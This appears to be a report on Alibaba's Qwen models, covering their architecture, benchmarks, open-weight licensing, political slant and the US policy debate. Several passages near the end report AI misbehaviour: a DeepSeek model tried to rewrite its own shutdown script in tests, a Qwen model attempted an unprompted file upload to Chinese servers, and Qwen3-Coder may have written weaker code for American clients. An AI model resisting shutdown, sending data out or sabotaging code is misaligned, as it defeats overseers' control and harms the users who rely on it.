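1. A hash function, a fixed formula that turns any input into a number, converts the pair into eight row numbers and the group of three into eight more.
2. The software fetches those 16 rows from the table. Each row holds 128 numbers that the model learned in training.
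3. It joins the rows into one vector of 16 × 128 = 2,048 numbers.
4. In the second layer, learned gates decide how much of this vector to add to the model's own working vectors, depending on the text so far.

The table has 20.5 billion parameters, which makes about 160 million rows. That is far too few for every phrase to have its own, so different phrases have to share rows. A vocabulary as large as Qwen3.5's allows about 62 billion pairs of tokens, or nearly 400 for each row, and many more groups of three. Using eight rows for each phrase helps, because two phrases that share one row will rarely share all eight.

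The table adds very little work per token. The 16 rows take up 4,096 bytes at 16 bits, while the active parameters take up about 2 gigabytes at 4 bits. The tokens alone determine which rows are needed, so the software can fetch them while the graphics card works on the first layer. This makes it practical to keep the table in main memory or even on a solid-state drive (SSD).

The best evidence about what such a table stores comes from DeepSeek, which developed a similar design called Engram. Kellogg reports that DeepSeek switched off the table in a finished model and measured how much of its score it lost:

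| Kind of task | Share of the score lost |
|---|---|
| Factual recall | 56–71% |
| Mathematics and other step-by-step problems | 33–64% |
| Programming | 24–42% |
| Reasoning that needs knowledge | 22–28% |
| Common sense | 15–19% |
| Reading comprehension | 7–19% |

Factual recall suffered most, which suggests that a lookup table could help with the small Qwen models' greatest weakness. Mathematics suffered too, so the table stores more than facts. The test exaggerates the table's contribution because the model had learned to rely on it. A model trained without a table would have stored some of the same information elsewhere. DeepSeek tested its own model, and Qwen's may divide the work differently between the table and the rest of the model.

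### The real size of the "35B"

The "35B" in the name covers only the main language model. The n-gram table adds 20.5 billion parameters, and the module for predicting several tokens at once adds about 2 billion. Qwen's page on Hugging Face lists 57 billion in total. Faisal puts the active parameters at 3.8 billion, so the "3B" is also a little low.

The memory needed on the graphics card has hardly changed, because the table can stay off the card. Unsloth's *Qwen4 35B-A3B* gives 20.5 to 24.7 GB for 4-bit versions without the table, compared with 22 GB for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. At 8 bits, the model takes 40.5 GB without the table and 62.3 GB with it. A 3-bit version needs about 18 GB of memory if the table is on an SSD.

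InsiderLLM's *Qwen 4 35B-A3B Is Here* (2026) tested a 4-bit version, a 35 GB download that includes 11.5 GB for the table. The model generated about 127 tokens per second on a 24 GB RTX 3090 and 34 on a 12 GB RTX 3060. Forcing the table onto the graphics card made the model 60 times slower, so the table is better kept in main memory or on the drive.

### Qwen4-35B-A3B against other models

The table compares Qwen4-35B-A3B with other models on version 5 of the Intelligence Index. Scores of 32 and above come from Artificial Analysis's announcement of version 5 (2026). Most of the others come from *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), a report on the release by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, and the score for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next comes from PyTorchKR.

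| Model | Index, version 5 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 | 32 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 28.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 28 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 26 |
| **Qwen4-35B-A3B** | **25** |
| Ling-3.2-air (124 billion parameters) | 23 |
| **Qwen3.8-27B**, Inkling 2 Mini, Nanbeige4.3-33B | 20 |

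Artificial Analysis published the highest scores on 27 October, with the first release of version 5, so they may differ slightly from scores on version 5.0.2. Stronger models have come out since, so in December Qwen4-35B-A3B was at least 33 points behind the best models, with less than half their score. But it had the highest score among models with fewer than 5 billion active parameters.

It leads Qwen3.8-27B while using only about a seventh as many parameters per token. In February, the dense 27B had been the stronger of the two designs. The new model is also ahead on 10 of 12 tests in Alibaba's own results. 智东西 reports that each index task cost $0.55, about a sixth of the cost with Qwen3.8-27B. Alibaba says that Qwen4 models take fewer turns to finish a job and use shorter reasoning in each, so longer reasoning probably does not explain the higher scores.

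The comparison with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next shows what size still adds. Alibaba released that model in August as a preview of the Qwen4 architecture. It has 125 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active, plus a 51-billion-parameter n-gram table. Qwen4-35B-A3B has about a third of the total and is almost four points behind on the index. Each model wins six of Alibaba's 12 tests:

| Test | Qwen4-35B-A3B | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
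|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional (medicine) | 47.4 | 34.8 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 61.8 | 58.7 |
| FrontierCode-AA 2.0 (changes to real software projects) | 16.1 | 27.1 |

The smaller model also had nearly four more months of development. If Alibaba gave the larger architecture the same newer training, the gap would probably be wider.

### What constant size reveals about training

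The comparison with the 235-billion-parameter model involved changes in both size and method. Comparing models of the same size makes the effect of the method easier to see.

The dense models give the clearest result. Six months after Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.8-27B scored far higher with the same number of parameters and the same mixture of attention layers. Qwen3.5-27B was not close to the limit of what 27 billion parameters can do, which a comparison with a larger model could not have shown.

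Qwen4-35B-A3B is weaker evidence that method alone produced the gain. Its main model is the same size as Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, but its n-gram table increases the total parameter count by more than half. A version trained without the table would show how much of the gain comes from those extra parameters.

Models of the same size can differ in how much computation went into training them. Training a 27B model on twice as many tokens takes about twice as much computation, but the finished model takes no more memory and runs no slower. Alibaba has not published the training data for these models, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from longer training. The difference hardly matters to someone choosing a model to run at home, but it matters a great deal for Alibaba's argument that progress does not depend on scale.

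Distillation from a larger model may also have contributed, as it did with the small Qwen3 models. One possible teacher is Qwen4-Max, a strong model with 2.4 trillion parameters that Alibaba released 18 days before Qwen4-35B-A3B. Alibaba could also have used another company's model, and US agencies have accused it of training on American models' outputs.

Part of Qwen3.8-27B's 22-point lead could also come from training on test material, because public questions and answers are more likely to be in a newer model's training data. Version 4.1.1 of the index still included GPQA Diamond, which had been public for years. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped that test in September because the best models had nearly reached the top score, and gave more weight to tests with hidden answers to prevent gaming.

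Qwen4-35B-A3B's five-point lead is less open to this doubt, since 60% of version 5 depends on private tests or hidden answers. The gap between the best model and the best open-weight model widened from 3 points on version 4.3 to 12 on version 5. Open models may have benefited more from familiar tests, but the new tests are also harder and cover different skills. One of the two widest gaps was on HLE-Diamond, a revised version of the older Humanity's Last Exam, so familiarity is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

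## What open weights allow and what they put out of the developer's control

Alibaba has replaced the three open Qwen3.5 models with newer ones, but it cannot take the old ones back. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone keep using, changing and selling them, and Alibaba cannot see what people do with their copies. The model cards include no safety scores. In an outside test, two smaller Qwen3.5 models did not refuse questions about subjects censored in China, but their answers matched the Chinese government's position.

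### What Alibaba published

| Item | Published | What follows for outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Finished weights of the 27B, 35B-A3B and 122B-A10B | Yes | They can run, measure and retrain the models |
| Base weights of the 35B-A3B | Yes | They can give the model different later training |
| Code for running the models | Yes | They can follow every step of the calculation |
| Training code | No | They cannot repeat the training |
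| Training data | No | They cannot check it for test questions or political slant |

Without the training data, nobody outside Alibaba can look up which accounts of Chinese history the models were trained on or which answers the company rewarded. Testers have to infer both from the models' behaviour.

### What the licence permits and requires

Apache 2.0 is a standard software licence with no fee, no limit on the number of users and no banned uses. It also covers any Alibaba patents that the models rely on, though a user who files a patent lawsuit over the models loses that protection. Alibaba cannot revoke the licence for anyone who follows its terms.

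The licence sets few conditions. Anyone who passes on a copy must include the licence, keep the existing copyright notices and mark the files they have changed. They may not use Alibaba's trademarks to suggest that the company endorses their version. Alibaba gives no warranty, so a business that builds on the 27B generally bears the risk of the model's mistakes.

The duties apply only to distributing copies. A company that runs a modified Qwen model on its own servers and sells only the answers does not have to tell customers which model produced them. Such use can stay hidden for some time. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the American company Anysphere built its Composer 2 coding model on one from China's Moonshot AI, and this became public only when an independent developer recognised the underlying model.

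### Who uses Qwen models

CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reports that Qwen has been downloaded more than 3 billion times and names Airbnb and Uber as users. The download figure does not show how many people use the medium models. It does not measure Qwen's total users either, because automated systems often download the same files repeatedly.

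Airbnb told congressional investigators that it runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. IANS does not specify which Qwen versions these are. Airbnb has paid Alibaba nothing for them, so this use would not appear in Alibaba's sales figures.

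The best evidence that the medium models are used is the work other people have built on them. Unsloth, apolo13x and mudler published compressed versions. García-Carrasco and colleagues used the 27B and the 35B-A3B to study agents on a home graphics card, and NVIDIA compared its own model with the 122B-A10B. Most of this work required a downloadable copy.

### What Alibaba can no longer do

If Alibaba deleted the files from Hugging Face, existing copies would keep working and their owners could legally upload them elsewhere. Alibaba also receives no record of the prompts given to a local copy. It can block a customer who misuses a model on its cloud, but it can't block someone who runs a model locally.

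Users also have to install corrections themselves. When Unsloth fixed the fault in Qwen3.5's chat template, people had to download the new version, and anyone who didn't hear about it kept the old one. A serious safety flaw would likewise spread and remain in copies that users hadn't updated. By contrast, Alibaba could fix Qwen3.5-Flash, the hosted version, for all its customers at once.

Safeguards that a company runs around a hosted model do not come with the weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that when Concordia AI, which evaluates AI risks, tested a DeepSeek model, it tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and in 12% with them.

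Retraining can also weaken a model's built-in safeguards. In a joint report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), the chairmen of two US House committees put the cost of doing this to a recent model from the Chinese company Zhipu at a few thousand dollars of computing. That model is far more capable at hacking than Alibaba claimed the Qwen3.5 medium models to be, but users are equally free to alter both.

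People also use that freedom to remove restrictions that many users object to. anoni.net's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) describes a modified Qwen3.8-27B that the company Interpretic AI released in October. On 113 politically sensitive questions in Chinese, an AI judge found censorship in 98 of the original model's answers and four of the modified model's. Interpretic did not name the judge and has an interest in the result, but a drop from 98 to four is hard to explain by marking errors alone.

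### The missing safety scores

The benchmark tables on Qwen's model cards cover subjects from competition mathematics to medical images, but none of the tests measures whether the models refuse to help with a cyberattack or a weapon, or whether they treat political subjects fairly. The closest is HallusionBench, which checks for mistakes about what an image shows. Alibaba may well have run safety tests in private, but companies that use the open models have no published safety scores to compare and have to do their own testing before offering a model to customers.

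The independent tests described below cover political questions, so they provide little evidence of how Qwen3.5 responds to requests for help with a crime. A model may refuse such requests even if it never refuses a political question.

### Answers on subjects censored in China

Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, tested Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, two of the small models released a week after the medium series. The Chinese-language part of the test had 16 prompts on eight subjects, including Tibet, Xinjiang and the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored each answer from 1, for neutral and factual, to 5, for pure official talking points. Frank counted refusals separately.

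| Model | Developer | Refusals out of 16 | Average score of the other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alibaba | 1 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | Alibaba | 4 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Alibaba | 0 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Alibaba | 0 | 5.00 |
| GLM-4-9B | Zhipu | 3 | 1.08 |
| Phi-4-mini | Microsoft | 4 | 1.83 |

Frank also asked about comparable events in other countries, such as the 1970 shootings at Kent State University in Ohio. Every model scored about 1 on those questions, so a general weakness in history does not explain the Qwen models' other answers. GLM-4-9B shows that a Chinese developer's model does not have to answer as the Qwen models did.

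Frank concludes that Alibaba's models have moved from refusing to steering. The evidence for steering is stronger than for a steady trend in refusals, which rose from one to four before falling to zero. A test that counted only refusals would have given the Qwen3.5 models a perfect score.

The perfect 5.00 calls for some caution. It comes from one AI judge, and Frank found that such judges reported political evasion two to three times as often as people did. Two of Qwen3.5-9B's answers were short stock phrases that the judge also labelled as partly refusals. The Chinese prompts were accusatory or provocative, so a student's neutral question might get a better answer. Sixteen prompts is also a small sample. In another part of the study, Moonshot's Kimi-K2 seemed to censor Chinese subjects 88 percentage points more than Western ones when Frank used eight prompts, but the gap fell to nine points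 when he used 32.

Frank did not test the medium models, but they probably behave similarly, since they belong to the same generation. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) extends this kind of test to pictures. It tested seven Chinese models, including Qwen3.5-9B with thinking off, on a core set of 200 images.

Tests of later Qwen models support the same conclusion. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), the German company Aleph Alpha asked six Chinese models 967 sensitive questions and judged only 17 to 41% of each model's answers balanced, compared with 70% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 92% for Mistral Small. Qwen3.6's answer to a question about censorship in the United States began with a fairly balanced account and ended by defending China's management of the internet. Aleph Alpha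 sells European governments an alternative to such models, so it benefits if Chinese models score much lower than others, but it published its method and sample answers.

*How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), written for the testing company Vals AI, reports more mixed results. Recent Chinese models sometimes criticised the Chinese government sharply. They leaned further towards official positions when asked in Chinese than in English, and usually less when they worked as coding agents. American models' answers also varied with the language, but much less. Some retrained Qwen models leaned less towards official positions than the originals, but still did so at times.

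Running a model locally avoids a cloud service's content filter, but any censorship trained into the weights remains. *SeekerGym* (2026), a test of how well models gather information, used the older Qwen3-235B-A22B through Alibaba Cloud. The service's filter blocked every step of the work on the Wikipedia articles about the former Chinese leaders Jiang Zemin, Hu Yaobang and Li Peng.

The slant may also spread to models that learn from Qwen's output. Aleph Alpha found the party line in 17% of answers from Nemotron-Cascade 2, the NVIDIA model that Yang and colleagues compared with the 35B-A3B. It suspects the cause is about 3,500 training examples written by DeepSeek and Qwen models. Jarvis AI puts the whole training set at 9.3 million examples, so these would be about one in 2,700. That is a small share to have such an effect, so the explanation remains a guess.

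This matters little for cleaning up a timetable or fixing a bug, but a great deal for history lessons, journalism and research on China, where an official slant in a fluent answer is harder to notice than a refusal.

### Code and network traffic

In October, the company Hirundo reported a test in which Qwen3-Coder, an older Alibaba model, wrote the same web service for different clients. Standard attacks broke into 70% of the versions written for an American defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one. anoni.net points out that Hirundo chose the task with the clearest gap out of 11, tested only one model and could not tell whether anyone had created the gap deliberately. Hirundo also publishes a modified version of the model. The result is weak evidence of sabotage, but it is a reason to check generated code for security holes, which is wise with any model.

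The other claim comes from Cohere, a Canadian competitor. Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, reports that the company saw the attempted upload once, in a rare test result, and warned that Qwen models might contact Chinese servers unprompted. Weights only produce text, so a file leaves the computer only if the surrounding software carries out the model's request. People who give a local model tools can prevent such uploads by restricting which addresses those tools may reach.

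### The dispute over American firms' use

In a report of 20 November 2026, House committee chairmen John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, both Republicans, call American firms' growing use of Chinese open models a security risk. They compare it with the spread of Huawei and ZTE telephone network equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace. They argue that models are even harder to remove, because people can rename them and build them into other products. Their 12 recommendations include a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work, a record of the models inside each product, and an American programme to build open models (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

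Users mostly cite cost as their reason for choosing open-weight models, along with control over their data and the freedom to adapt a model. The American cryptocurrency company Coinbase cut its AI costs by almost half after making Chinese models, from Zhipu and Moonshot rather than Alibaba, its engineers' default, according to *Chinesische KI-Modelle gewinnen im Ausland an Beliebtheit* (陈, 2026), an article from a Chinese state outlet. Coinbase also changed how it routed and cached requests, so the models account for only part of the saving.

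The committees' own evidence on dependence is mixed. DoorDash, the food delivery company, told them that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system would take six months, but it could stop using most of the others almost immediately. The committees also accept that running models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China.

Alibaba cannot switch off a downloaded copy of Qwen3.5 the way a supplier can stop sending Huawei parts. The chairmen's argument is stronger for later models. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to China's best systems. A company that stayed with Qwen3.5 would avoid both restrictions but would be using an ageing model.

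The political tests also support their concern about hidden slant. Their warning about hacking is serious, but it calls for a remedy other than barring American contractors from using Chinese models, because attackers can download those models either way.

The chairmen wrote that American developers had yet to match the Chinese models' combination of price, performance and flexibility. But Google's open Gemma 4 31B, which is similar in size to Qwen3.5 27B, came close to it in outside tests.

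The US government has so far tried to discourage the use of Chinese models rather than ban them. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a September bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that in November the administration was considering a rule that would make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, though it was unclear whether the idea had much support. Licences like Apache 2.0 do not require this disclosure.

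### The distillation charges

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026) reports that Alibaba was one of the six. The House chairmen say major Chinese developers collected the American models' answers through fraudulent accounts and proxy networks that disguise where requests come from.

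Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) that Chinese officials had defended the practice as a standard technique during talks in July. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

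The charge is against the company, and it does not establish that Alibaba trained any of the four Qwen3.5 medium models this way.

### DeepSeek's conditions for its strongest weights

DeepSeek, another of the accused companies, later published a policy on 3 December 2026 that requires one approval to offer a model on its hosted service and a separate one to release the weights. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes the policy as restricting when the company may open its weights. DeepSeek says it remains committed to open models, partly because they let outsiders inspect how a model behaves.

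To decide whether to release the new model, DeepSeek will compare it with the strongest downloadable model and with the leading closed models, according to ChinaTechNews. The first comparison presumably measures how much danger a release would add, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally capable one is already public.

Alibaba's model cards for the medium series describe no such check. The models might well have passed one, because Alibaba had released the stronger Qwen3.5 flagship eight days earlier. But comparing ability alone would leave out the lower hardware requirements, which are why people wanted the smaller models. The flagship needs a server, while the 35B-A3B runs on an ordinary gaming computer, so far more people can run it, including those who would misuse it.
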